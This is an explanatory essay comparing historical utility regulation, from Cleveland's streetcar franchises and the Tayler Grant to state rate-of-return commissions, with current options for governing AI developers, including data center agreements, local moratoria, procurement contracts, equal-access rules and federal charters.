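Terms that helped the city could deter investors, and a short franchise could cost riders more than a long one. The imaginary company that spent $1 million on track collects $200,000 a year in fares and pays $120,000 in running costs, so it needs twelve and a half years to get its money back, ignoring interest. Under a five-year franchise it would have recovered $400,000 by the end, and the other $600,000 would depend on the council's goodwill. To be sure of recovering the whole $1 million in five years, it would have to collect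 $320,000 a year from riders, or 60 percent more.

### Bidding for the right to be the monopoly

In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that customers with only one supplier need not pay a monopoly price. Even where it makes no sense for several companies to serve the same street, they can compete for the contract, and the city can give the exclusive right to whichever company promises customers the lowest price. In the earlier gas example, one company could supply a million units for $1.1 million. A bidder asking $1.50 a unit would lose to one asking $1.30, and the bidding would stop near $1.10, where the winner just covers its costs. The city would not need a commission to work out what gas costs, because the bids would reveal it.

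Demsetz's example was automobile license plates, for which a state can take new bids every year. Oliver Williamson, another economist, replied in 1976 that a utility's assets last for decades and have little use elsewhere. Nobody writing a contract can foresee twenty years of changes in cost and technology, so the parties will have to renegotiate, and by then the losing bidders are no longer competing. Shorter contracts bring the bidders back, but the incumbent knows the condition of its mains and has a trained workforce. A challenger also has to buy those mains from the incumbent, which has an incentive to inflate the price.

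Williamson's main example was cable television in Oakland, California. The winner of a 1970 franchise offered basic service for $1.70 a month, about half the next-lowest bid. It then fell behind schedule and exceeded its cost estimates. The city relaxed the terms because starting again would have been worse.

A council could exploit renewal too. Troesken describes how politicians might accuse a company of poor service, refuse to renew its franchise, put a low value on its plant and share the gain with the newcomer who bought it. Companies anticipated this, and Troesken finds that few competed for urban franchises and that cities typically had to allow prices at or near the monopoly level to attract anyone. A defender of Demsetz could fairly answer that most councils never held an honest auction, but when Cleveland advertised for bids on a three-cent line in 1902, it received only one, from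 a former business associate of the mayor.

### Ceilings, bribes and the nickel fare

Fixed price ceilings worked badly whether prices rose or fell. Cleveland's 1867 franchise allowed the People's Gas Light Company to charge up to $3 per thousand cubic feet. By the early 1870s the company was charging only $2, because prices in general were falling and gas had become cheaper to make, so the ceiling did not limit what it charged.

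A generous franchise was worth a great deal, and promoters paid for it. In Chicago in 1894, a railway company's promoters gave four councilmen $25,000 each and others $8,000 each, and one politician reportedly received $100,000. In St. Louis in 1898, a streetcar promoter spent about $250,000 on bribes, at $3,000 to $17,500 per politician. In Demsetz's auction that money would have gone to riders as lower fares. A former Chicago comptroller, W. J. Onahan, believed that proper payment for the city's franchises would have let it stop taxing property altogether. Onahan was probably exaggerating, but the bribes show that companies were willing to pay for something the city gave away. (This is the simplest case of Troesken's claim that each method of control produces its own form of corruption.)

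A generation later, streetcar companies had the opposite problem with their fare ceilings. Many franchises fixed the fare at five cents, which suited the companies while prices fell, but consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920. Suppose a company in 1914 spent three cents of each fare on wages, power and repairs, leaving two for taxes, interest and dividends. If its running costs doubled by 1920, each ride cost six cents to provide but still brought in only five.

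By the spring of 1919, at least fifty urban streetcar systems could not pay their debts and were in receivership, run by court-appointed managers. President Wilson appointed the Federal Electric Railways Commission that year to investigate, and it reported in 1920. The commission blamed the nickel fare, but also companies that had issued more stock and debt than their property justified, and competition from automobiles. It saw little hope of new investment while fares stayed rigid. It thought contracts that tied fares to costs were promising but still experimental.

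### Seventy-cent gas in Chicago

Meanwhile, some cities had stopped relying on contracts. State laws passed between 1900 and 1909 let them set rates directly, which solved the problem of outdated rate ceilings but also let politicians campaign on promises of a specific rate.

Illinois gave Chicago this power over gas in 1905. Carter Harrison ran for mayor in 1911 on a promise to cut the rate from 85 cents to 70, as did several council candidates. After they won, the city hired W. J. Hagenah, an expert from Wisconsin's utility commission, to study the companies' costs. Hagenah recommended 77 cents and said anything lower would deny the companies a reasonable return. The city fired Hagenah and hired Edward Bemis, who had run Cleveland's waterworks under Johnson, at five times the pay. Bemis recommended 70 cents, and the council adopted it.

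The sequence looks damning, but it does not prove that 77 cents was the right rate. A fair rate depends on what the plant is worth, and honest experts could disagree about that enough to change the rate by more than seven cents. The gas companies sued and won after nearly two decades in state and federal courts.

In 1891, Cleveland's council ordered a cut in the gas rate from $1.00 to 60 cents without studying costs at all. San Francisco's supervisors erred in the other direction. They had won election promising 75-cent gas, but in 1906 fifteen of the sixteen took bribes from the gas company and set the rate at 85 cents.

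Troesken found that Chicago's companies extended their gas mains more slowly after the city gained power over rates. A company that expects its rates to be cut after the next election has good reason to delay laying pipe. The slowdown could have had other causes, such as fewer streets left to serve, but Troesken also cites studies that link strict municipal regulation to lower investment in gas and water across the country.

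### Cleveland's three-cent fare

Tom Johnson made a fortune from streetcars before he became the best-known opponent of the streetcar companies. Reading Henry George changed his mind. George argued that the community creates the value of land and should collect it through taxes, and Johnson applied the same reasoning to the right to run streetcars on a public street. Cleveland elected him mayor in 1901 on a promise of a three-cent fare, when a ride cost about five cents. He wanted the city to own the streetcars, but Ohio law forbade it.

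So Johnson tried to create a competitor through new franchises. Ohio required a new company to get the written consent of most property owners along its route, while an existing company could extend its lines without it. The two established companies paid owners to refuse, and the new company paid them to agree. A court threw out the first three-cent franchise in June 1902, and within a week the state supreme court struck down the city's charter. Bremner (1943), in *Tom L. Johnson*, counts fifty-eight injunctions against the city and the low-fare companies over the whole fight. Many eventually failed, but each one stopped construction for a while and scared off lenders.

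In 1903 the established companies merged, and the city granted a franchise to another low-fare company, the Forest City Railway. Banks friendly to the old company would not finance the new one. In 1906 Johnson and the newspaper owner E. W. Scripps personally guaranteed Forest City's stockholders a 6 percent return, risking $400,000 between them with no share in any profit. The first three-cent car ran that November. Two months later the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that some of the old company's most important franchises had expired in 1905. Johnson won reelection in 1907, and the old company agreed to negotiate.

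After about a hundred meetings, the two sides agreed to value the old company at $22 million and to sign a lease under which the merged Cleveland Railway Company would own the track and cars and the Municipal Traction Company would run them. Municipal Traction had only $10,000 in stock and a salaried board with no stake in Cleveland Railway. It would pay Cleveland Railway's stockholders 6 percent and spend any surplus on better service. Johnson regarded the board as unofficial trustees for the public until Ohio allowed the city to own the lines.

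Municipal Traction took over in April 1908. In May three quarters of its workers went on strike for a raise that the old company had promised them. Business was depressed, the fare was three cents, and the owners could take the lines back if they did not receive their 6 percent, so any shortfall had to come out of wages or service. Riders noticed the decline in service, and that October they voted down the franchise behind the lease by 605 votes. A federal judge, Robert Tayler, put Municipal Traction into receivership.

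Lough thinks the old company almost certainly organized sabotage. Crowds pushed past conductors without paying, and passengers handed over large bills to use up the conductors' change. This disruption probably made matters worse, and with a margin of 605 votes it may have decided the referendum. But because its fare and its payment to the owners were both fixed, the operator was in trouble as soon as revenue fell, whether or not the old company was behind the crowds.

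### How the Tayler Grant worked

Voters rejected another three-cent franchise in August 1909 and voted Johnson out in November. By then both sides had agreed to let Judge Tayler write a settlement. Voters approved it in February 1910 by 27,307 to 19,197, although Sidlo, in *Cleveland's Street Railway Settlement*, doubted that one voter in a hundred understood its main provisions. The settlement, known as the Tayler Grant, was a service-at-cost franchise, under which fares rise or fall automatically to give the owners a fixed return.

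It began with an agreed value of $24,091,600 for the company's property. About $9.4 million of this was debt, and the remaining $14.7 million belonged to stockholders, who were to receive 6 percent a year, or about $881,000. Spread over the 228 million rides of 1910, that was less than four tenths of a cent per ride.

Whatever the company earned above its running costs, repairs and depreciation went into an "interest fund," which paid the interest and dividends. The fund started with $500,000. If the fund rose above $700,000, the fare was supposed to drop one step on a ten-step scale, and if the fund fell below $300,000, the fare was supposed to rise one step. The scale ran from four cents, or seven tickets for a quarter, down to two cents, and service began at three cents with a one-cent charge for transfers. If costs rose until the company lost a tenth of a cent on every ride, the fund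 would shrink by $228,000 a year and trigger a higher fare in ten or eleven months. Either side could take a disputed change to arbitration, so the adjustment was slightly less automatic than it was reputed to be.

The city controlled routes and schedules through a street railroad commissioner, whom the mayor appointed and could dismiss without giving a reason. The company paid the commissioner and staff, who could inspect every payroll and voucher. If the company defied an arbitrators' ruling on service, it could lose up to one percentage point of its dividend until it obeyed. But only the company could propose extensions and improvements.

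Tayler also included provisions to address the renewal problem that Williamson would describe sixty-six years later. The grant ran until 1934. If fewer than fifteen years remained and the city had not renewed, the company could charge the maximum fare and use the surplus to pay down its capital. This protected investors from losing their money when the grant expired and gave the city a reason to renew early. The grant also let the city buy the system, once state law allowed it, for the cost of rebuilding the property, less depreciation, plus 10 percent. The formula included nothing for the franchise itself.

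From 1918 the city could also name another buyer willing to accept a return at least a quarter of a percentage point lower. The company could keep its property by matching or beating the offer. This resembles Demsetz's auction, but bidders had to compete only on the return to stockholders, even though wages, power and repairs cost far more than dividends. A quarter point on the stockholders' capital was worth about $37,000 a year, or a sixtieth of a cent per ride. A challenger also knew that the company could match any offer worth making.

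### Fares and service after 1910

Lough reports that the fare stayed at three cents through 1917. According to the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History, ridership rose from 228 million in 1910 to 450 million in 1920. The city's population grew by about 42 percent in those years, which explains less than half of the increase. The low fare probably explains some of the rest, though wartime factory work raised streetcar ridership in other cities too.

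The city and the company then amended the grant to let the fare rise with inflation above the original four-cent maximum. Riders paid more, but the company survived a period in which fixed fares bankrupted many other companies. Johnson, who died in 1911, had complained that the maximum fare and the valuation were both too high. His complaint about the maximum fare looks mistaken, since four cents proved too low.

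Service at cost had handled rising costs well for two decades, but it gave less protection against the automobile. Raising fares restores the owners' return only if enough passengers keep riding, and by the 1930s they had other ways to travel. The company struggled to maintain its aging cars and meet its fixed payments, let alone modernize. The city bought it in 1942 for $17.5 million. Service at cost also gave managers little reason to economize, because they could earn stockholders no more than 6 percent however well they ran the cars.

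### Data center permits and community benefit agreements

A new data center needs local permission, often a zoning change as well as a building permit. This is the closest thing a city has to a franchise over an AI developer, which does not need the city's streets. Some local governments add a community benefit agreement, a contract in which the developer promises the community specific payments or improvements. Howell (2026), in *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean*, found people in McLean County, Illinois, divided over whether such agreements build trust or are empty promises.

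Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement* (2026) describes a $110 million Maryland deal that also requires the data center developer, Catellus, to adopt environmental measures. The package includes a $30 million elementary school and a water reclamation system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*.

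| Term | Streetcar franchise | Data center permit or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 to 50 years, then renewal | Usually no renewal date, though tax breaks may expire |
| Price to customers | Maximum fare | None |
| Service duties | Routes, cars, transfers | Limits on noise, water use and building size |
| Payment | Lump sum, share of receipts, paving | Taxes, community payments, roads and pipes |
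| Purchase option | In some contracts | Rare |

The missing price clause is the biggest difference. Cleveland's riders lived in Cleveland, so the city could take its share of the monopoly's profit as lower fares. A data center's customers may live anywhere, and a town has no practical way to negotiate a lower price for them. It would have just as much trouble setting rules for how an AI developer tests or releases a model. The other party to the contract is often a landlord, such as the property developer Catellus, and the companies that train AI models may be its tenants or its tenants' customers.

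Enforcement is also weaker than it was under the Tayler Grant, which let Cleveland's commissioner read the company's payroll. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) compares ten agreements and 42 local ordinances. Officials told the federation that an agreement can add to a zoning ordinance but cannot replace one. Several also knew of no data center that had closed, so nobody has tested the clauses about dismantling one. The federation's *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026) adds that developers and officials often negotiate under non-disclosure agreements. Many residents therefore cannot read an offer until their council has settled it.

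### What a city can bargain with

Because a data center developer can usually pick another town, a town's permission is worth only as much as its site's advantage over the next-best one. If a developer expects a profit of $400 million at one site and $370 million at another, the first town can ask for up to $30 million in concessions. If it asks for more, the developer leaves, even though the project could easily afford it. If a third town offers a site as good as the first, competition between those two towns drives the $30 million toward zero, and tax breaks can make it negative.

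It is therefore hard to judge whether residents benefit overall from an announced payment without knowing how much tax the city gave up. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, deals with Google and the data center company QTS will bring in about $56 million for the community, according to the mayor. Temple, Texas, approved a $38.5 million infrastructure deal with the developer Rowan together with a tax break (Williams, 2026, *Temple council approves Rowan data center tax break, $38M investment deal*). *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a study of Georgia, found that the state has no consistent standard and that results depend heavily on each county's political capacity.

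A town's strongest bargaining assets are things a developer cannot quickly find elsewhere, such as a large site with water and an early connection to the electric grid, though state commissions control much of what a data center pays for that electricity. The town can also gain leverage from a developer's need to avoid delay. Leading AI chips are useful for training frontier models for about four years, so a six-month delay wastes roughly an eighth of that period if the developer's chips have arrived and cannot be used elsewhere. Restrictions in one county can also strengthen its neighbors' bargaining position, since developers have fewer places to threaten to move to.

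Panelists at a National League of Cities meeting said that cities have the most leverage before they sign anything and that most do not use it (Lawrence, 2026, *Cities have leverage over data center developers, experts say*). Cities have less leverage later because a developer with its permits in hand usually has a legal right to build under the rules that applied when it got them. This is so even though the theory of sunk investment seems to predict the reverse, since a developer that has poured $500 million of concrete can no longer credibly threaten to leave. Cleveland gained its leverage when the old franchises expired, but a building permit normally never expires once the building is up. A city that wants a second negotiation has to create an occasion for it, for example by making a tax break expire after ten years.

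### Votes and moratoria in 2026

Many local governments now refuse data centers instead of bargaining over them. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 moratoria and other restrictions in 445 counties through October 2026, all but 69 adopted that year. More than half of the counties had no recorded data center project when they acted.

Miklian argues that a developer's threat to build elsewhere works on officials who want the investment but not on residents who want the project gone. This correctly explains how a town can block a project, but a town that wants a school or a quieter cooling system from the developer gets neither if the developer leaves.

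It is harder to tell how often restrictions stop a project. By October 2026, developers had started building 16 percent of the projects that a county restricted within six months of their announcement, compared with 47 percent of other projects. But most of the projects under early restrictions were less than a year old. After adjusting for announcement date and size, Miklian puts the gap at 7.9 percentage points, but the margin of error includes zero. Any effect may be small partly because moratoria often exempt the projects that prompted them. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for 180 days in March 2026 but let two large projects already seeking permits continue.

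On November 3, 2026, voters took the restrictive side in all 42 data center questions that Miklian identified, with a median of 77 percent of the vote. Most of the places had voted Republican in 2024, but Democratic ones voted the same way. Ten of the questions were only advisory. In a broader count for the year through November 13, 46 of 47 measures went against data centers (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

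Miklian's list leaves out an exception, Harwood, North Dakota. Voters there rejected extra reviews for large developments by 325 to 105, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The measure would not have affected the data center already under way there, and the mayor disputed that the vote was simply a verdict on data centers.

Monterey Park, California, had gone furthest in an earlier vote. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that 88 percent of voters backed a citywide ban that only another public vote can lift. The developer whose proposal started the dispute had already withdrawn in March, according to Governing, and an industry group complained that the city had declared itself closed for business. Johnson objected to the Tayler Grant partly because a friendly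 council could release the company from its obligations without asking the voters, and Monterey Park's public-vote requirement guards against a similar risk.

Clarksville, Arkansas, voted the other way on December 1, after construction had begun, approving up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center (Platt 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city will lease the project to the developer's companies, which will make agreed payments in place of property taxes. Opposition had started only when crews began clearing trees (Platt 2026, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*). By then, rejecting the bonds would have changed the financing but not directly stopped construction.

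State legislatures can overrule all of this, much as Ohio's laws and courts frustrated Johnson. Miklian's records include 438 state bills on data centers, most of them active in 2025 or 2026.

### Purchasing contracts and OpenAI's profit cap

Governments can bargain with AI developers more directly as customers. In July 2025 the U.S. Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An executive order that month directed federal agencies to require political neutrality in the language models they buy, and to charge suppliers that break the terms for the cost of removing their models. These contracts can set terms for the model itself, which a zoning board cannot do. Several capable companies also want them, so the bargaining is closer to Demsetz's auction than anything Cleveland achieved.

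The leverage is still modest, since a $200 million contract is about 1.5 percent of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025. Renewal could also become a problem. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 each. An agency that has rebuilt its work around one product will find it expensive to leave when the price goes up, so Williamson's objection applies to software as well as to gas mains.

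The nearest thing in AI to the Tayler Grant's fixed return was a limit OpenAI placed on itself. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Cleveland's stockholders would have needed more than 1,600 years of 6 percent dividends to collect as much on the same investment. Any profit above OpenAI's cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so the cap did not lower prices for customers.

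OpenAI removed the cap before it limited anyone's return. In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. Investors had also pressed for the change, and SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on a restructuring. That October OpenAI replaced the capped shares with ordinary stock and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the company. It had to negotiate with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but no contract with the public required a vote on the change.

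## State commissions and regulated rates

By 1907 both reformers and utility companies had reasons to take rate-setting away from city councils. One of the earliest advocates of public rate control ran an electric company. Some councils had set gas rates without studying costs, and San Francisco's supervisors had taken bribes. Alternating current let one power station serve many towns, each with its own council. A small town could not afford an engineer to check a company's accounts, but a state commission could hire a permanent staff and cover the whole territory.

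### Insull's bargain

In June 1898 Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison, spoke to the National Electric Light Association, a trade group he led as president. He proposed that each electric company receive an exclusive franchise for its territory and in return accept public control of its rates, which he said should reflect "cost plus a reasonable profit." The energy writer Bradley, a critic of utility regulation, reprints the speech.

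Insull's main argument for protecting electric companies from competition was that it reduced interest, which he called by far the largest part of their costs. He said competition frightened investors into charging more for their money, and the rivals eventually merged anyway. If lenders want 8 percent from a company with competitors and 5 percent from a protected one, a $10 million system costs $300,000 a year less to finance under protection, and a regulator can pass the saving on to customers.

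Insull also wanted to stop cities from going into the electricity business. *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure* (McGuire and Granovetter, 1999) reports that the number of publicly owned electric plants grew by 53 percent between 1902 and 1907. Most were small, and together they made up 27 percent of the country's plants but 8 percent of sales. Still, New York, Chicago, Milwaukee and Cleveland were considering their own plants. Some private companies bribed city officials, persuaded General Electric not to sell equipment to cities, or got bankers to refuse loans for public plants.

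Regulation was a more respectable defense against a city takeover, since voters angry about high rates had less reason to support one if a public body already controlled rates. McGuire and Granovetter say Insull wanted that body to be a state commission, though in the speech itself he refers only to "public control" and even to "conserving municipal control." Few other executives agreed with him in 1898.

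Historians disagree about Insull's motives. McDonald's *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (1958) portrays him as a realist with an outstanding record of public service, while McGuire and Granovetter describe a campaign to shut out other kinds of supplier. The two accounts are compatible because cheaper borrowing could help both customers and the company, even though only the company gained from keeping the city out.

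### The National Civic Federation study

In 1905, the National Civic Federation, an organization of business, union and academic leaders, began comparing public and private utilities in the United States and Britain. It published three volumes in 1907. All 21 members of the investigating committee agreed that competition between utilities had failed. Nineteen favored regulated monopoly, under either city or private ownership. Twenty thought cities should be able to take over private companies and borrow the money to do so. The committee did not say whether cities or states should do the regulating.

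Some contemporaries saw the Federation as a neutral investigator, and others saw it as an opponent of public ownership. Public plants gave its committee detailed accounts, but private companies refused to open their books. The members could not agree on what the evidence meant, so each side wrote its own conclusion. Frank Parsons, a supporter of municipal ownership, found the public plants economical and relatively free of corruption. Charles Edgar of Boston Edison called them inefficient and a threat to democracy. The first press reviews described the study as inconclusive.

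The Federation's leaders were not neutral. Utilities, their executives and their suppliers paid almost all of the study's $150,000 cost, and the Federation's secretary, Ralph Easley, had fundraisers tell donors that the money would help fight municipal ownership. After publication, the leaders toured several cities, presenting the study over dinner as a recommendation for regulation. McGuire and Granovetter document all this from the Federation's letters, but they find only weak evidence that the utilities started the study. The vote for city takeovers also went against what the donors wanted.

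### Wisconsin and New York

The economist John R. Commons, who had directed research for the Federation's committee, then drafted Wisconsin's utility law of 1907, and McDonald traces the draft to his work on that study. The law extended the authority of the state's Railroad Commission, created in 1905, to gas, electric, water and telephone companies. A company could exchange its franchise for an "indeterminate permit," which lasted until the city bought the business at a price set by the commission. Nobody could open a competing utility unless the commission agreed that the public needed one. Insull got most of what he had asked for, but cities kept the right to buy the utilities that served them.

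Writers date New York's commission to 1905 or 1907, depending on whether they mean the first state body with power over gas and electric rates or the first general utility commission. In 1905, after an investigation of New York City's gas and electric companies, the legislature set up a Commission of Gas and Electricity. The investigation's lawyer, Charles Evans Hughes, became governor, and in 1907 his administration replaced that body with two public service commissions, one for New York City and one for the rest of the state. The new commissions also regulated railroads and streetcars.

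### How a commission sets rates

Under rate-of-return regulation, a commission first works out how much money a company may collect in a year:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + r × rate base

The rate base is the value of the company's assets after subtracting past depreciation, and r is the percentage return the commission allows on it. Suppose an electric company with a rate base of $10 million has annual costs of $3 million for coal, wages and repairs, $400,000 for depreciation and $300,000 for taxes. If r is 8 percent, the return is $800,000 and the allowed revenue is $4.5 million. If the company sells 90 million kilowatt-hours, it may charge 5 cents for each.

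If the company persuades the commission that the same assets are worth $15 million, the return rises to $1.2 million and depreciation, calculated on the higher value, rises to $600,000. Allowed revenue becomes $5.1 million, or about 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owners collect an extra $600,000 a year without investing more, and their actual return on what they invested is 14 percent instead of 8.

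Companies had several ways to inflate the investment on which their rates were based. Many had issued "watered" stock, with a face value far above the money they had put into the plant. McGuire and Granovetter say that Insull's plan would have counted all of that stock as real investment. Wisconsin's law instead required the commission to value the property a company actually used to serve the public, so commissions employed engineers to count poles and generators.

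The courts limited how low a commission could set rates. In *Smyth v. Ames*, a Nebraska railroad case decided three months before Insull's speech, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company was entitled to a fair return on the fair value of its property, and that rates below that level confiscated property without due process. In 1909 the Court let New York's 80-cent gas rate stand because the company still seemed likely to earn close to 6 percent.

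"Fair value" was hard to determine because the Court told judges to consider, among other things, the market value of a company's stocks and bonds, which depends on the rates. If investors want an 8 percent return, a company earning $800,000 is worth $10 million. If regulators cut its earnings to $600,000, its market value falls to $7.5 million, and $600,000 is again an 8 percent return, so almost any rate looks fair by this measure. The cost of rebuilding the plant, another item on the Court's list, did not depend on the rates, but it rose with inflation. Prices doubled between 1914 and 1920, and so did the cost of rebuilding a plant, even if nobody had spent any more money on it. The Court did not let regulators choose their own method until 1944, when *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* required only that the overall result be reasonable.

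### The incentive to overbuild

Even an honest rate base can distort a company's decisions. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company has reason to use too much capital if regulators allow it more than its investors require. Call the capital K and the return investors require i. A company earning exactly its allowed return has r × K left after its other costs, and it needs i × K to satisfy investors. Its extra profit is therefore

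(r − i) × K

and grows with every dollar it invests. If r is 8 percent and i is 6, each additional $1 million of plant is worth $20,000 a year to the owners.

Suppose the company can meet its evening peak either by building a $10 million plant that lasts 40 years or by paying factories $700,000 a year to shut down machines at that hour. In its first year the plant costs $850,000, with $250,000 in depreciation and $600,000 for the return investors require. Paying the factories is cheaper, but the company recovers that operating cost without profit. If it builds the plant, customers pay $1.05 million that year, and the owners keep the extra $200,000.

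The incentive reverses if r falls below i, since each new investment then loses money. Commissions can also refuse to let rates cover wasteful projects, and a company that cuts its costs between rate hearings keeps the savings until the next one. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* nonetheless describes the same bias in today's electric utilities. Utilities have little reason to use digital controls to get more out of existing lines when new lines would add to the rate base.

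### What an AI company's rate base would look like

When the formula is applied to a data center, the charge depends heavily on depreciation. The table shows the first-year charge for an asset that costs 100, excluding operating costs and taxes.

| Asset | Assumed life in years | Depreciation | Return at 8 percent | First-year charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 50 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Power plant | 40 | 2.5 | 8 | 10.5 |
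| AI chips | 6 | 16.7 | 8 | 24.7 |
| AI chips | 5 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| AI chips | 4 | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| AI chips | 3 | 33.3 | 8 | 41.3 |

Misjudging a power plant's useful life by ten years changes the charge by 5 percent, while misjudging the life of chips by three years changes it by as much as 67 percent. The allowed return, which lawyers dispute in electric rate cases, matters much less for chips. Raising it by one percentage point adds 10 percent to the charge for a 50-year plant but less than 4 percent to the charge for five-year chips.

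Nobody knows the right useful life to assume for an AI chip, as the gap between Kshirsagar's and Epoch AI's estimates shows. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. Those choices affect only reported profits. Under price regulation they would set customers' bills, and a company would have reason to give its regulator a shorter estimate of chip life than it gives its shareholders.

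Equal annual depreciation may be wrong in any case. Epoch AI found that computation per dollar rose seventeenfold between Nvidia's leading chips of 2016 and 2022, which means that the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 38 percent a year. If that continued, a year after chips were bought for 100, new equipment that did the same work would cost 62. If customers were charged for the whole loss, they would pay 46 in the first year, made up of 38 in depreciation and 8 in return. But a chip shortage could keep the resale price well above 62, in which case 46 would be far too much.

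Rate-of-return regulation works poorly without a monopoly. If a commission depreciates AI chips evenly over five years and they are obsolete after three, 40 percent of their original cost is still in the rate base. An electric company can spread that loss over customers who have no other supplier, but an AI company's customers would move to a competitor that had not made the same mistake.

Setting a rate for a frontier model is harder still. If a training run costs $1 billion, the first-year charge is $1.08 billion when the model has a useful life of one year and $580 million when it has two. A commission would also have to decide whether customers should pay for failed training runs. Rate regulation might also reward the wrong kind of research. A developer earning a return on its chips would profit from buying more, and would shrink its rate base by finding a method that needed fewer. Averch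 and Johnson were writing about telephone companies, so applying their argument to AI developers is an extrapolation, but the arithmetic is the same.

A simple price ceiling would avoid the need to calculate a rate base, but AI prices fall so quickly that the ceiling would soon become useless, as Cleveland's early limit on gas prices did.

### Which parts of AI resemble a utility

Price control is only one part of utility law. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Vanderbilt law professor Sitaraman (2026) asks separately which layers of AI deserve regulation and which tools suit them. Sitaraman describes the traditional test for a utility as a family resemblance. Utilities tend to be inputs to many other activities and to provide services that customers cannot resell. Competition also tends to be limited, for example by natural monopoly or oligopoly, network effects, high switching costs, or the need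 for suppliers to connect with one another.

By this test cloud computing is the best fit in AI. It is a service, other businesses depend on it, and moving to another supplier is expensive. Frontier models fit when developers sell access to companies that build applications on them, though competition among models is stronger. Most applications serve a final user, so they fit poorly. Chips are goods that a buyer can resell, which leaves Nvidia outside the usual pattern. So is ASML, despite having the strongest claim to be a natural monopoly. (TSMC is arguable, since it sells the service of manufacturing other companies' designs.)

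The test is too broad to settle much about AI. Sitaraman's list of businesses once under utility law includes blacksmiths, grain elevators and slaughterhouses. Nie and colleagues favor utility status for the cloud but acknowledge that nobody has successfully extended utility law to a new industry in decades. The case for treating AI as a utility has to rest on what particular regulatory tools would do.

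The most detailed proposal is for equal access. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes barring model developers from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similar customers, including the developers' own products. The paper's main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's Claude. After reports in 2025 that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the startup's access. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help their main competitor, but Anthropic also sold its own coding tool.

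Windsurf could have turned to other models, and market leadership changes. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half in late 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40 percent. They argue, however, that a series of short monopolies can be worse for startups than one long one, because even a few months as market leader may be enough for a developer to ruin a customer. That is plausible for a startup built around a single model, but less so for one that can switch models in an afternoon.

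An equal-access rule needs no rate base, since a regulator only has to compare what two customers get. But equal prices can still be unfair. If a developer charges everyone $10 for a task, including its own coding division, an outside rival pays $10 while the division's payment stays within the firm. The developer could then sell the finished tool for $9, a price its rival could not match. Partly for this reason, Vanderbilt University (2023) recommended structural separation alongside nondiscrimination in a policy brief. The brief also called for interoperability, which would let customers connect suppliers' systems or switch between them.

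A duty to serve goes further than equal access, because the company must accept any customer willing to pay the standard price. This was simple for streetcars, but an AI developer needs to refuse some customers for safety reasons. Ramzanali and Rajan accept refusals to deal with terrorists and criminals. Other refusals are harder to judge, because a developer could cite safety when it cuts off a competitor, and a regulator would need enough technical knowledge to tell whether that was the real reason.

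### Charters and a federal agency

Licensing suits safety better because the government can set conditions before a company sells anything. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the most ambitious version, a framework that Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released on October 1. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a ten-year charter from Congress, and smaller companies would need one from a new National AI Charter Authority. High-risk systems would need to pass tests in government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. The framework is not yet a bill and does not define an AI company.

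Jayapal's model is the national bank, but a charter that a legislature must renew also resembles a streetcar franchise. A ten-year term would hurt investment less than it did in the streetcar business, because chips either earn back their cost or fail to do so well before the charter expires. The political risk looks much the same, because every few years Congress would decide whether some of the world's richest companies could stay in business, giving them a strong reason to spend money on influencing Congress.

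A permanent agency, rather than the legislature, would decide individual approvals. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls on Congress to create one with authority over safety testing, competition and data, and criticizes the current use of laws meant for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. A commission would have had to hold a proceeding and give reasons that a court could review.

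Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed lighter oversight by a body that the industry runs itself. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal securities laws under a government agency's supervision, while AI has no equivalent laws or agency.

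AI industry leaders' support for a FINRA for AI resembles Insull's support for state regulation, but Insull wanted a protected territory in return for controlled prices, and a FINRA for AI would neither protect territories nor control prices. Its members could still gain if they wrote safety standards that small competitors could not afford to meet.

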